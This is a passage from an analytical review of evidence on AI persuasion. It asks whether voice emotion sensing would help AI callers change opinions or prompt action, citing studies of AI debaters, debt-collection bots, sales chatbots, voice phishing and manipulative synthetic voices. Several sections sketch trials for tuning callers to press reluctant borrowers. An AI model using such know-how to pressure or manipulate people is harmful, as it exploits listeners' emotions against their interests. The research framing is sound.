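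Even that overstates what the voice contributes. A text system might already identify the caller's state from her words 60% of the time. If audio raises this to 65%, the average effect rises by only half a percentage point, from 10 to 10.5.

#### The case for a larger gain

The best reason to expect more from live signals is that they provide feedback. A profile indicates what people like the caller tend to care about, but a sigh after the argument about buses suggests that the argument has failed with this caller. A system that detects the sigh can work out when to try something else, which it could not do from demographic data alone.

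A listener's voice may also reveal emotion that her words hide, as with the bare "sure" mentioned earlier. Personal information may have added little in the UK experiments because participants could type out their concerns, whereas a reluctant caller may never state hers.

The reward model's results offer some support for reacting to each turn. Using it to select replies based on the conversation so far added 2.32 percentage points in open-source models, more than five times the average gain from personal information. A similar model trained on recordings could learn which pauses precede a change of mind without anyone labeling them as doubt.

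It is unclear how much of that 2.32 pp came from adaptation, because a reward model can also pick replies that would be more persuasive to anyone. In these models, it also increased the number of factual claims. The reward model added only 0.63 pp in the commercial models, which may have produced more uniform drafts to choose from.

The same experiments offer weak evidence that a system needs training to use personal information well. In the second experiment, personal information increased the persuasive effect of open-source models by 0.25 pp without special training in persuasion and by 0.89 pp with a reward model. An untrained voice model might likewise detect a listener's doubt without becoming much more persuasive. But the pattern did not hold for commercial models in the third experiment, where the gain was 0.77 pp without a reward model and 0.35 pp with one. The intervals around these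 estimates are wide enough that both differences could be due to chance.

#### The case for a smaller gain

A system that listens for doubt is meant to estimate how far the listener disagrees. In the first UK experiment, personalized models received this as a number from 0 to 100, along with the participant's written reasons. In the first round of conversations, which covered ten issues, this information changed the persuasive effect by +0.06 percentage points in one group of models and −0.06 in the other. In a second round, on a much broader set of issues, it added 0.62 points, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.01. If an exact score and written reasons add so little, an uncertain guess from someone's tone may add even less.

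The score described the participant only at the start of the conversation. A sensor could follow changes as the conversation went on, which that experiment did not test. But participants could also report those changes themselves. If someone writes "that's fine, but what about disabled drivers?", a text system can detect both that she has accepted one argument and which objection remains.

An emotional signal is much less specific than personal information. It may show that a caller is unconvinced, but not whether she is worried about disabled drivers, distrusts the council or wants to end the call. To find out, the system has to ask, and a transcript would also contain her answer. Sensing then helps the system ask at the right moment. A text system could get some of this benefit by routinely asking what still bothers her, although doing so too often would become tiresome.

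Choosing the right approach for each person may also matter little. In the UK experiments, one set of instructions described six persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to social norms, and let the model choose among them. These instructions were 1.37 pp more persuasive than the basic ones, while instructions to present facts and evidence to everyone were 2.29 pp more persuasive. Instructions to frame the issue around the listener's moral values were 0.78 pp less persuasive than the basic ones. The models may have been poor at matching strategies to people, but if one strategy works best on most listeners, even perfect knowledge of their state can't add much.

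The case for a smaller gain from emotion sensing is better supported because it rests on large randomized comparisons, while the case for a larger gain depends on what vocal cues would add and how well a system can read them. Those comparisons all used typed conversations, so they are most informative about people who explain what they think. Emotion sensing has more room to help when callers give one-word answers and the system has only a minute to persuade them. An experiment could test this by randomizing whether the system asks open or only yes-or-no questions. If vocal cues convey information that the words leave out, audio should have a larger advantage over a transcript when the questions are yes-or-no.

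## Text systems against expert persuaders, and the value of listening

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they recruited, including canvassers and competitive debaters, who spend years learning to judge how people are taking an argument. This is some evidence that such skill doesn't account for most of persuasion, but the contest took place in typed chat, where the experts couldn't hear anyone either. The result is therefore better evidence about what persuades in text than about the value of skilled listening.

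The paper appeared in June 2026. The team, which includes researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, later revised it under the title *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The June version reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in which persuaders tried to sway 6,923 people.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a UK policy, such as a higher state pension age or a social media ban for under-16s, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a person or an AI system, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes and rated the policy again. The AI systems ran on six models from four developers. All had instructions to persuade with information, the approach that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

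The human persuaders included 132 ordinary workers from Prolific. The researchers also ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and kept the best 87. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

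| Persuaders | Persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims but gained only 1.0 pp, indistinguishable from zero.

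No individual beat the AI either. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 pp, against 13.9 pp for the AI. People within the same group differed little, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 pp. If some of them were much better at working out what a stranger needed to hear, and this mattered in text, their results should have varied more.

The canvassers' result is harder to interpret. Despite their experience, they did about as well as the tournament winners. Their skill may depend on seeing and hearing people, in which case they could not use much of it in a text chat.

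The AI's lead was larger among people who began with lower agreement. It was 8.7 percentage points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for someone at the 75th. So an AI that could only read text did best against human persuaders with doubtful people, even though they are the people with whom sensing doubt should be most useful. Some of the difference may reflect the scale, since a person who starts near 100 has little room to move up.

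### An AI held to human length and speed

The debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and average about 51 words.

The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day to correct the overall average. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment, its target for the rest would have dropped to 42. The constrained AI therefore matched the debaters' average message length, but not the length of each message.

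Under these limits the AI only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp (95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its effect was 4.2 pp smaller than the unconstrained AI's. The constrained AI could still read everything the participant wrote, but it could no longer say a lot in reply.

The researchers think the lost material was mainly factual. By an automated count, the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation, or claim density, fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of people and AI models in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds about as much persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40.

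Participants' ratings of their chat partners fit this explanation. When the AI was constrained, its ratings for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points. Its ratings for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell by about half as much, and it seemed more human.

Claim density may not be the whole explanation. The experiment randomized length and speed but not the number of claims, and a shorter reply also has less room for examples or for answering each of a person's objections. The 89% figure comes from group averages, and the human data come from only four groups.

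The coached debaters also fit the pattern poorly. Coaching raised their claim density by about 1.6, or 54%, which implies fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared human and AI persuaders at equal claim density, with the constrained AI included, the humans were 1.4 percentage points ahead (interval −0.1 to 3.0). People may have contributed something that a count of claims misses, perhaps a better sense of which point mattered to the other person. But the interval includes zero, and the estimate slightly favored AI persuaders when the constrained AI was left out.

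### How much a voice system can say

A voice system can't deliver 294 words in an instant. The following calculation illustrates what speech might cost it.

The two versions of the paper give medians of 7 and 6 turns per conversation. At 6.5 replies per conversation, the unconstrained AI would write about 1,900 words and the constrained AI about 330. A voice system that spoke for half of a 14-minute call, at an assumed 150 words a minute, would say 1,050 words.

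That pace may be optimistic. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, spoken conversations with GPT-4o averaged 1,310 words in 10.37 minutes, or about 126 words a minute, apparently counting both speakers and including the pauses between them. At that rate, the system's half of a 14-minute call would be about 880 words.

A spoken call would therefore hold around half as many of the system's words as an unconstrained chat, but about three times as many as a constrained one. The effect on persuasion depends on how tightly the system packs its claims. The unconstrained AI made one claim for roughly every 52 words, and the constrained AI one for every 28. If the persuasive effect really does follow the logarithm of the number of claims, and nothing else about the medium matters, the two measured conditions give an estimate of the loss:

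L = 4.2 × ln(37/c) / ln(37/12)

Here c is the number of claims in the call and L is the loss in percentage points compared with unconstrained text.

| Format | Words from the AI | Claims | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained text | 1,900 | 37 | 0 |
| Call with one claim per 28 words | 1,050 | 38 | about 0 |
| Call with one claim per 52 words | 1,050 | 20 | 2.2 pp |
| Constrained text | 330 | 12 | 4.2 pp |

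With 880 words instead of 1,050, the losses for the two calls would be about 0.5 and 2.9 pp. On these assumptions, emotion sensing would have to add as much as about 3 pp for the voice system just to match the text system. Personal information added 0.43 pp in the large UK experiments.

The calls with almost no loss are probably unrealistic, because the system has to make a claim about every 11 seconds while it is talking, to someone who can't reread anything. Emotion sensing might help a little, since a system that detected that a caller was getting lost or impatient could slow down or drop evidence she no longer needed.

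How much emotion sensing could achieve depends on why a large number of claims persuades people. Each person may care about only a few considerations, which 37 claims are likely to include. A system that could tell from a caller's voice which claim had interested her could do as well with far fewer. But people may be impressed by the amount of evidence, in which case choosing claims well would not make up for having time for fewer of them. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by fixing the number of claims and varying whether the system selects them to fit the person's concerns.

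Speech would also help human persuaders. The debaters' 54 words in 95 seconds amount to about 34 words a minute, less than a quarter of the assumed speaking rate. The chat interface slowed them further, since they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied. In a spoken contest, people could say far more than in these chats, and the AI could say less. This may partly explain why GPT-4o, which was also an older model, did worse than human speakers in OpenAI's voice test. In the revised paper, Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion to text-based conversation and note that speech differs from text in many ways besides pace.

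### Whether attentive listening changes minds

Much of the appeal of emotion sensing comes from the belief that people are easier to persuade when they feel heard. In several earlier US field experiments, canvassers combined personal stories with nonjudgmental listening and durably reduced prejudice. *Listen for a change* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) separated the listening from the stories.

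They had trained professional canvassers hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the United States, on the subject of unauthorized immigration. Chance decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. A separate random draw decided whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening. According to The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), an article in a student newspaper, this meant asking open-ended questions, avoiding judgment and showing engagement. The design produced four kinds of conversation:

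| | Ordinary conversation | High-quality listening |
|---|---|---|
| No story | Neither ingredient | Listening alone |
| Story | Story alone | Story and listening |

The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, both immediately and five weeks later. Listening gave participants a better impression of the canvasser and made them think more about the issue, but it did not make the conversation more persuasive.

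Santoro and colleagues describe the experiment as well powered, but it could still have missed a small benefit. If each of the four groups had about 371 people, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier examples, comparing the two groups that heard the story would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 pp. A more precise outcome measure would make smaller differences detectable. The result is therefore evidence against a large benefit from listening, but it does not rule out a benefit of a point or two, which is about what emotion sensing might be expected to add.

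The experiment also differed from a test of emotion sensing because it varied how attentively the canvassers behaved, while all of them could see and hear the participants. Canvassers who told the story had the same story to tell whether or not they listened closely, whereas a persuasive system could respond to a hesitation by switching arguments without showing that it had noticed. The null result is evidence against trying to persuade people by sounding attentive, but it is less informative about a product that uses what it hears to change its argument.

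*Listening to understand*, by contrast, reports four experiments in which speakers who met with better listening during a disagreement ended up with less extreme attitudes. The researchers compared poor, moderate and high-quality listening, using a video scenario in one experiment and live conversations in the other three. They argue that good listening makes people feel more connected to the listener and reflect less defensively on their own views.

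However, people can become less extreme without moving toward the persuader's position on average. If one person moves from 90 to 80 on a 100-point scale and another from 10 to 20, both have become more moderate, but their average is still 50. A campaign for the city-centre charge in the earlier example would gain support among opponents but lose as much among supporters. Because the comparison was with poor listening, it is also unclear how much of the benefit came from good listening and how much from avoiding the harm of bad listening. A voice system that misreads its callers could do the same kind of harm.

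Text systems already make people feel attended to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than professional canvassers, although it could not hear them. But feeling attended to may not change opinions much. Frantzi and colleagues found that flattering and accommodating behaviour by a spoken AI was associated with higher ratings of its persuasiveness but not with larger changes of opinion. At least 87% of conversations in each condition contained such behaviour, so there were few conversations without it to compare.

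### Changing opinions and prompting action

The fundraising experiment measured real donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm whose team had raised more than £820,000 for Save the Children. Participants talked by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, or had a neutral conversation with an AI. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

In the June version of the paper, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The interval for the difference runs from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants also rated it higher than the canvassers on six other ways a conversation can lead someone to give, including how strongly it stirred their emotions. A system can evidently arouse emotion in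 people without being able to sense it in their voices.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back to see whether these effects had lasted, a median of 10 months after the first two experiments, 5 months after the one with canvassers and 4.5 months after the one on donations. The effects on attitudes had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. When given a new £1 bonus, people who had talked with a fundraiser no longer donated detectably more than the control group. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. An effect that fades may still be useful to a fundraiser, who needs only one donation.

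All the evidence on claim density comes from studies of attitudes, and it may not apply to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI systems tried to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

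Information about the issue did little to explain these gains. In the first experiment, instructions to use it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the two sets of instructions were about equally good at producing signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | Added signing |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the model choosing among them | 23.7 pp |
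| Implementation intentions | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | 20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 pp |

The table leaves out four strategies whose results fell between the third and last rows. Information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective at producing signatures. The amount people said they had learned closely tracked the effects on support for the petition, but not the effects on signing.

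In the first experiment, the estimated correlation between attitudes and actions was 0.05, but with only 15 conditions the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The results on information are clearer because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions to use it.

If facts matter less for action, it may matter less that a voice system conveys fewer of them, and emotional signals could matter more. One reason to think so is that, in the petition experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. Someone who agrees with a petition doesn't need another statistic, but she may be reluctant to give her email address or may want to put off the decision. On the phone, that reluctance could show as a pause when the system asks for her signature, and the system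 could respond by explaining how to unsubscribe.

This idea is untested. One of the eight strategies, emotional activation, tried to make people feel something about the cause, but the models did this in writing and did not sense anyone's feelings in a voice. It was not among the three most effective strategies. The strategies had fairly similar average effects, so there may be little to gain from choosing between them, although similar averages can hide large differences between people, as in the earlier example of doubtful and irritated callers. The combined strategy, which let the model choose techniques as the conversation went on, did best, though only by 2.5 pp. The model may have benefited from having more techniques available rather than from matching them to the person.

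The four-arm trial described earlier could test the idea by counting signatures as well as measuring opinions. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, so the results would be noisy. If around half of the callers signed, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,570 people in each arm. The researchers would also have to count signatures among all callers, not just those the system asked, because a system that detects reluctance could raise its success rate by asking only people who sound willing, without persuading any more people to sign.

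## Persuasion experiments with spoken AI

Phone calls provide the vocal cues that the canvassers and debaters lacked in typed chat. A large Chinese consumer lender has used automated callers since 2018 to press people to repay overdue loans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the lender's human callers, using records from April 2021 to December 2023. The outcome was money repaid, which is harder to change than a rating on a scale. The software received borrowers' speech but made almost no use of how they sounded.

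### The scripted debt collector

The software asked for the borrower by name, stated how much was overdue and for how long, and usually asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the reply into one of seven categories, each with its own scripts:

| Borrower's reply | Software's response |
|---|---|
| Agrees to pay within two hours | Records the promise and may ask for confirmation |
| Asks for more time | Asks for payment by the end of the day |
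| Cannot or will not pay | Answers the reason given, for example by suggesting a loan from family |
| Denies having a debt | Repeats the lender's name and that a debt exists |
| Says they have already paid | Asks them to check their account |
| Says they have set up automatic payment | Asks them to keep enough money in the account |
| Asks about the debt | Gives basic facts, such as how late fees work |

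With borrowers in the first three categories, the software also listed the consequences of not paying, such as a worse credit record and more phone calls. The scripts stayed the same however late the payment was.

If a reply fitted none of the categories, for instance because the borrower yelled or complained about the calls, the software repeated the warnings, referred the borrower to customer service and ended the call. It ended calls in a similar way when noise or a strong accent made the reply unintelligible, which happened in 0.4% of calls, and after a long silence, which happened in 22%. Many of those silences may have been voicemail or a phone that someone had put down, but the software would have responded in the same way to a borrower who was embarrassed or working out what she could afford. This differs from the earlier example of the city-centre charge, where a pause was a reason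 to ask another question.

### The repayment gap

Each month, the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts owed by people who were late for the second time. It randomly assigned half of these debts to the software from day 2 to day 5 after the due date, and to human callers from day 6. Human callers handled the other half throughout. The sample contained 147,424 debts. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount borrowers had repaid by a given day, counting later payments at slightly less than their full value.

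| Days after the due date | Software first, then humans | Humans throughout | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 points |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 points |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 points |

Human callers closed most of the gap within days of taking over, but a small difference remained a year later. Borrowers first called by the software were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

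A second comparison shows what happened when humans did not take over. The lender permanently left nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of remaining principal to the software, and gave larger ones to human callers by day 6. Among debts near that cutoff, the software's shortfall was 9.2 points after 30 days and 4.6 points after a year.

These gaps are not persuasive effects in the sense used so far, because every group received calls. The software may have persuaded many people to pay, but the experiment shows only that human callers persuaded more.

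### Why the software collected less

Human callers phoned more often, averaging 6.1 calls per borrower on day 2, compared with 4.8 for the software. The lender assigned borrowers to its human callers at random, and Choi and colleagues used differences between those callers to estimate the effect of calling more often. The software's longer waits between calls accounted for about 1.7 of the 8.8 points.

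Human callers also pressured borrowers by phoning their "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues. From April 2022, the lender barred both human and AI callers from doing this before day 5. The gap through day 4 fell from 13.3 points before the change to 9.4 after it. Calls to these contacts had always been rare on day 2, so they can't explain the gap that already existed by then.

The first call that each borrower answered gives a closer view of the conversations themselves:

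| First answered call on day 2 | Software | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 28 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Borrower promised to pay | 44.2% | 65.0% |
| Borrower paid something the same day | 27.3% | 44.8% |
| Paid the same day, among those who promised | 34.4% | 53.9% |
| Paid the same day, among those who did not promise | 21.7% | 27.9% |

About 21 percentage points fewer borrowers promised to pay when they spoke to the software, but most of the gap in payments came from what borrowers did after the call. If the software had obtained promises from 65% of borrowers, and the rates at which people paid with and without a promise had stayed the same, same-day payment would have risen only from 27.3% to 30.0%. This calculation is rough, since the extra people who promised might have behaved differently from those who promised anyway.

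Differences in how the callers recorded promises don't explain this. A research assistant read 100 calls that the software had logged as promises and agreed that 84 were. If the other 16% paid as rarely as people who made no promise, the payment rate for genuine promises would be about 37%, still well below 54%. Human callers risked a pay deduction for logging a false promise, so the promises they logged may have been firmer, but that can't account for the difference in payments across all borrowers.

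#### Scripts and the synthetic voice

The rigid scripts probably did some harm. The software's calls clustered around 30 seconds, while human calls varied much more in length, which may reflect the human callers' ability to handle complicated situations. The lender also upgraded the software five times, mainly to improve its speech recognition and language understanding. Between the first and fourth versions, the amount collected by day 5 rose by 3.0 points, about a quarter of the 12-point gap, apparently because the software got better at understanding what borrowers said.

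The synthetic voice was easy to recognize as a machine's, but the share of calls that ended within 10 seconds was almost the same for software and human callers. Fifteen minutes after the call, about 5% of borrowers in each group had paid. After two hours, 11.4% of those called by the software had paid, compared with 18.1% of those called by humans, even though the software had asked borrowers to pay within two hours.

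This delay may have occurred because borrowers felt less bound by what they had told a machine. Choi and colleagues favour this explanation, citing earlier research in which people minded doing wrong less in front of a machine than in front of a person. Slower reminders may also have contributed. After a promise, the software waited an average of 214 minutes before calling again that day, compared with about 95 minutes for a typical human caller. Choi and colleagues estimate that this difference could account for another 1.4 points of the day-2 gap, although the relationship between reminders and repayment was not statistically significant.

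The lasting damage also suggests that being called by a machine put borrowers off. Borrowers whose first call came from a human at a weekend, or from an inexperienced human, also repaid less at first, but they caught up within days. The improvement from the first to the fourth version of the software did not reduce the long-term harm either. However, even the weak human callers were far better than the software, so a human as ineffective as the software might have done the same damage.

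#### Whether hearing emotion would have helped

The software's inability to respond to emotion could have cost the lender money in at least two ways. A human caller could calm an angry borrower whom the software would have dismissed, and could press for details after a reluctant "OK, I'll pay." The software had a scripted request for confirmation, but it did not use the borrower's tone to decide when to ask for it.

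Much of this would not require emotion sensing, though. An angry borrower usually says something angry, and a language model could respond to that from a transcript alone. Vocal cues would matter most when a borrower makes a promise but sounds reluctant.

The results for different borrowers don't settle whether difficult conversations were the main problem. If they were, the software should have done worst with people at high risk of default. In the randomized experiment, its initial shortfall was smallest with those borrowers. In the comparison of small debts, however, its shortfall with them kept growing for about 30 days and ended up the largest. Choi and colleagues suggest that low-risk borrowers mostly need a reminder, while high-risk borrowers need persuasion, which the software was less able to provide.

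The evidence that people feel less obligation to a machine is stronger than the evidence that missing their emotions had an effect. Broken promises and lasting damage support the obligation explanation. Missed emotion is also a plausible explanation, but no version of the software was equipped to handle the calls differently, so there was no comparison to test it.

### What customers know about the caller

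An earlier field experiment in China comes closer to separating the caller's identity from its abilities. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a highly structured sales call from either a human worker or a voice chatbot, offering to renew a loan on attractive terms.

Customers who did not know they were speaking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient workers, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. For example, if 20 in 100 customers would have bought without the disclosure, only about 4 would have bought with it.

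Luo and colleagues found that customers perceived the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic when told it was a machine, even though the disclosure did not change what the software could detect or interpret in their speech. A low empathy rating is therefore poor evidence that a system has failed to detect someone's feelings, because people may give one simply on learning that they are talking to a machine.

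Several differences could explain the contrast with debt collection. Repaying a debt is a sacrifice, whereas customers might have wanted the loan renewal. Choi and colleagues also note that the sales experiment measured a single decision made within about a minute, so it could not have shown whether customers became less cooperative over the following year. The debt collector's voice also revealed from the start that it was software. If borrowers reacted to that voice as the loan customers reacted to disclosure, this alone could explain much of the software's poor performance.

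The loan-renewal result also shows that a rigid script can do well when the request is simple. A system can match a good salesperson without sensing emotion if customers mostly need to hear an attractive offer clearly.

The penalty for disclosure may have shrunk since 2019. Luo and colleagues found that it was weaker among customers with previous experience of AI, and that disclosing the caller's identity later also reduced it. According to the press release from the publisher, INFORMS, *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, some customers learned at the start of the conversation and others only later.

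More recent evidence also suggests that whether a caller is a machine need not decide whether a voice scam succeeds. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey experiment with 4,100 people in the United States. According to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the study, the strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether people thought the caller was an AI or a human. This is a correlation, and people may call a caller persuasive because they already feel inclined to comply. Participants also judged scam scenarios rather than deciding whether to part with their own money.

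Language models can replace the scripts of these older systems. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes an agent built from recordings of human sales calls. It was competitive with people in routine parts of a call but lagged behind them in complex persuasion. The developers suggest adding emotion recognition later so that the agent could adapt its tone to the customer. This is a sensible design idea, but the human lead in complex persuasion is not evidence that it would help, since people may also have been better at reasoning about unusual objections or at negotiating.

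### Experiments that changed the system's voice

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University used AI agents to study why men and women differ in how well they persuade people about politics. Women may persuade less because listeners associate their voices with less authority, or because women tend to argue differently from men. These explanations are hard to separate with human speakers, so the researchers had the agents hold phone conversations with 4,300 people, keeping the prompt constant and varying only the voice.

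The penalty for taking positions at odds with gender stereotypes applied only to female-sounding agents, while the choice of voice made no difference overall. An average close to zero can therefore hide effects that depend on the combination of speaker and message. Similarly, if emotion sensing helped persuade doubtful listeners but annoyed those who were already convinced, a trial that reported only the average might show no effect.

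It is unclear whether the agents received audio or transcripts. Preece's conference abstract on the same experiment, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, and the university's summary both describe "dynamic phone conversations," which either design could have produced, but don't specify which was used.

Whether the model received audio or transcripts affects how to interpret the gender effect. Agents given the same prompt may still make different arguments, because each responds to what the participant says. If people spoke more impatiently to a female-sounding agent and the model received their audio, it might have changed its arguments in response to their tone. Part of the gender effect would then come from the agent's reaction to the listener. If the model received only transcripts, it could have reacted only to differences in the participants' words. Either way, the researchers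 did not compare agents that could detect tone with agents that could not.

Commercial calls give more evidence that the best voice depends on the situation. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five randomized field experiments with 123,946 outbound chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one, and plain statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing. The voice's apparent age had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call was on a weekday.

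If no single tone is best, a system that picks the right tone for each person should do better than one that uses the same tone with everyone. However, a company would often know the conditions that Jia and colleagues identified before dialing, so it could choose the voice from a customer database and a calendar. Emotion sensing would improve on this only if the best tone also changed with the customer's mood during the call, which these experiments did not test.

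A voice can also have a very large effect in an artificial task. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) tested synthetic female Mandarin speech designed to manipulate listeners. In a question-answering scenario, an authoritative delivery raised the share of people who selected the promoted option from 22.7% to 77.3%. An emotional delivery raised shopping intentions from 3.12 to 3.76, but an exaggerated version did not raise them significantly above the neutral voice. In one scenario, however, an urgent voice reduced trust from 4.78 to 3.85.

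Effects this large could easily mask any benefit of emotion sensing, so the four-arm trial described earlier keeps the system's voice constant.

### Spoken and written persuasion

Few studies compare voice with text directly, and those that do mostly measure something other than persuasion. The belief-tracing study by Moore and colleagues did measure opinions, but its audio group had only 24 people. They spoke with GPT-5 for four turns about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid," and could record up to 30 seconds at a time. GPT-5 received only transcripts of what they said.

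Opinions moved significantly further toward the system's side than in the control group (p = 0.002), which shows that a system can persuade people in speech without access to their tone. The experiment did not measure how much tone might have added, and the size of the effect is uncertain because the control group had only nine people.

We also can't use the audio group to determine whether speech persuades better than text. Moore and colleagues had a text group of 32 people who discussed propositions from the same set over the same number of turns, but they did not randomly assign people to speech or text. They recruited some groups at different times and filled them by quota, and they advise caution in comparing them. Even with random assignment, groups of this size would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 15 points, assuming individual changes had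 a standard deviation of 20 points as in the earlier examples. Audio participants could also see a transcript as they talked, which would have let them reread an argument and so removed one of the expected disadvantages of speech.

OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4o compared the model's voice with human speakers but had no matching text group, so it doesn't show whether the model is more persuasive in speech than in text.

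*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and separately to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Participants talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The trial measured whether they would choose an AI or a human for emotional support in various situations. A change in that preference is an effect on attitudes, but ChatGPT was not arguing for it.

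The text and voice groups in the three-way design also differed in several ways at once. People in the voice groups spoke instead of typing and listened instead of reading, and ChatGPT may have had access to their tone. Comparing the neutral and expressive voices holds the medium constant but varies how ChatGPT sounded. To isolate the effect of ChatGPT hearing people's tone, the trial would have needed a group in which ChatGPT replied in the same voice but received only a transcript of what they said.

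Heiding and colleagues gave people either audio recordings or transcripts of scam calls. This comparison can show whether hearing a scammer is more convincing than reading the same words. But because the calls were already complete, the caller could not adapt to what participants felt.

The medium also affects how much people say to a system. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were significantly wordier than the written ones. The study concerns the structure of the debates, not changes of opinion. Its title describes only an association, so differences between the students or their debates could explain some of the contrast.

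The finding still fits the earlier point that people may say more aloud than they type, which is one reason the four-arm trial needs a transcript arm.

### What the systems could hear

These persuasion experiments varied who made the call, what the customer knew about the caller, or how the caller sounded. None randomly varied the system's access to the listener's vocal cues. The experiment that came closest to doing so did not study persuasion.

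In *Reading the Mood Behind Words* (2026), participants spoke to a virtual-reality character whose software could take account of the emotion in their voices. They read out scripted everyday sentences while acting happy, sad or angry. Most of the sentences were neutral in meaning, so participants expressed the emotion through their voices. A speech classifier sorted the recordings into happy, sad, angry or neutral. Because the wording stayed constant, the researchers could attribute differences in the participants' experience mainly to the emotional information from the voice.

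A persuasion experiment could use this method but would have to replace the acted emotions. Someone pretending to be angry probably sounds more distinct than someone slightly unconvinced, and the classifier had no category for doubt. Scripted sentences also don't let the participant raise an objection or change her mind.

A lender or sales company could run a more realistic test with the system it already uses. When the Chinese lender upgraded its software, it ran the old and new versions side by side and assigned debts to them at random. A similar trial could compare versions of a language-model caller that use the same voice and opening scripts. One version would receive only a transcript, and another would also receive signals of doubt or irritation from the borrower's voice. A third, the borrowed-signals arm, would receive the transcript with another borrower's signals.

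Such a test would need many calls, but the number would be practical for a company of this size. If 27% of borrowers paid on the same day with the transcript version, detecting an increase of 2 percentage points would take roughly 7,800 answered first calls per version, and detecting an increase of 1 point would take about 31,000. Later payments would matter too, because a caller that detects reluctance and presses harder might collect more that day but make the borrower less willing to pay the next month.

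## How well speech models hear emotion and hesitation

The four-arm trial described earlier could show a benefit from audio only if the model read listeners correctly often enough to help. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that current models detect some emotion from a voice, but in one recent comparison the best model identified the emotion in fewer than half of the recordings whose words gave no clue to it. Researchers have tested models much less on hesitation and doubt, although these matter more to a persuader than disgust or surprise.

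### How recordings get their emotion labels

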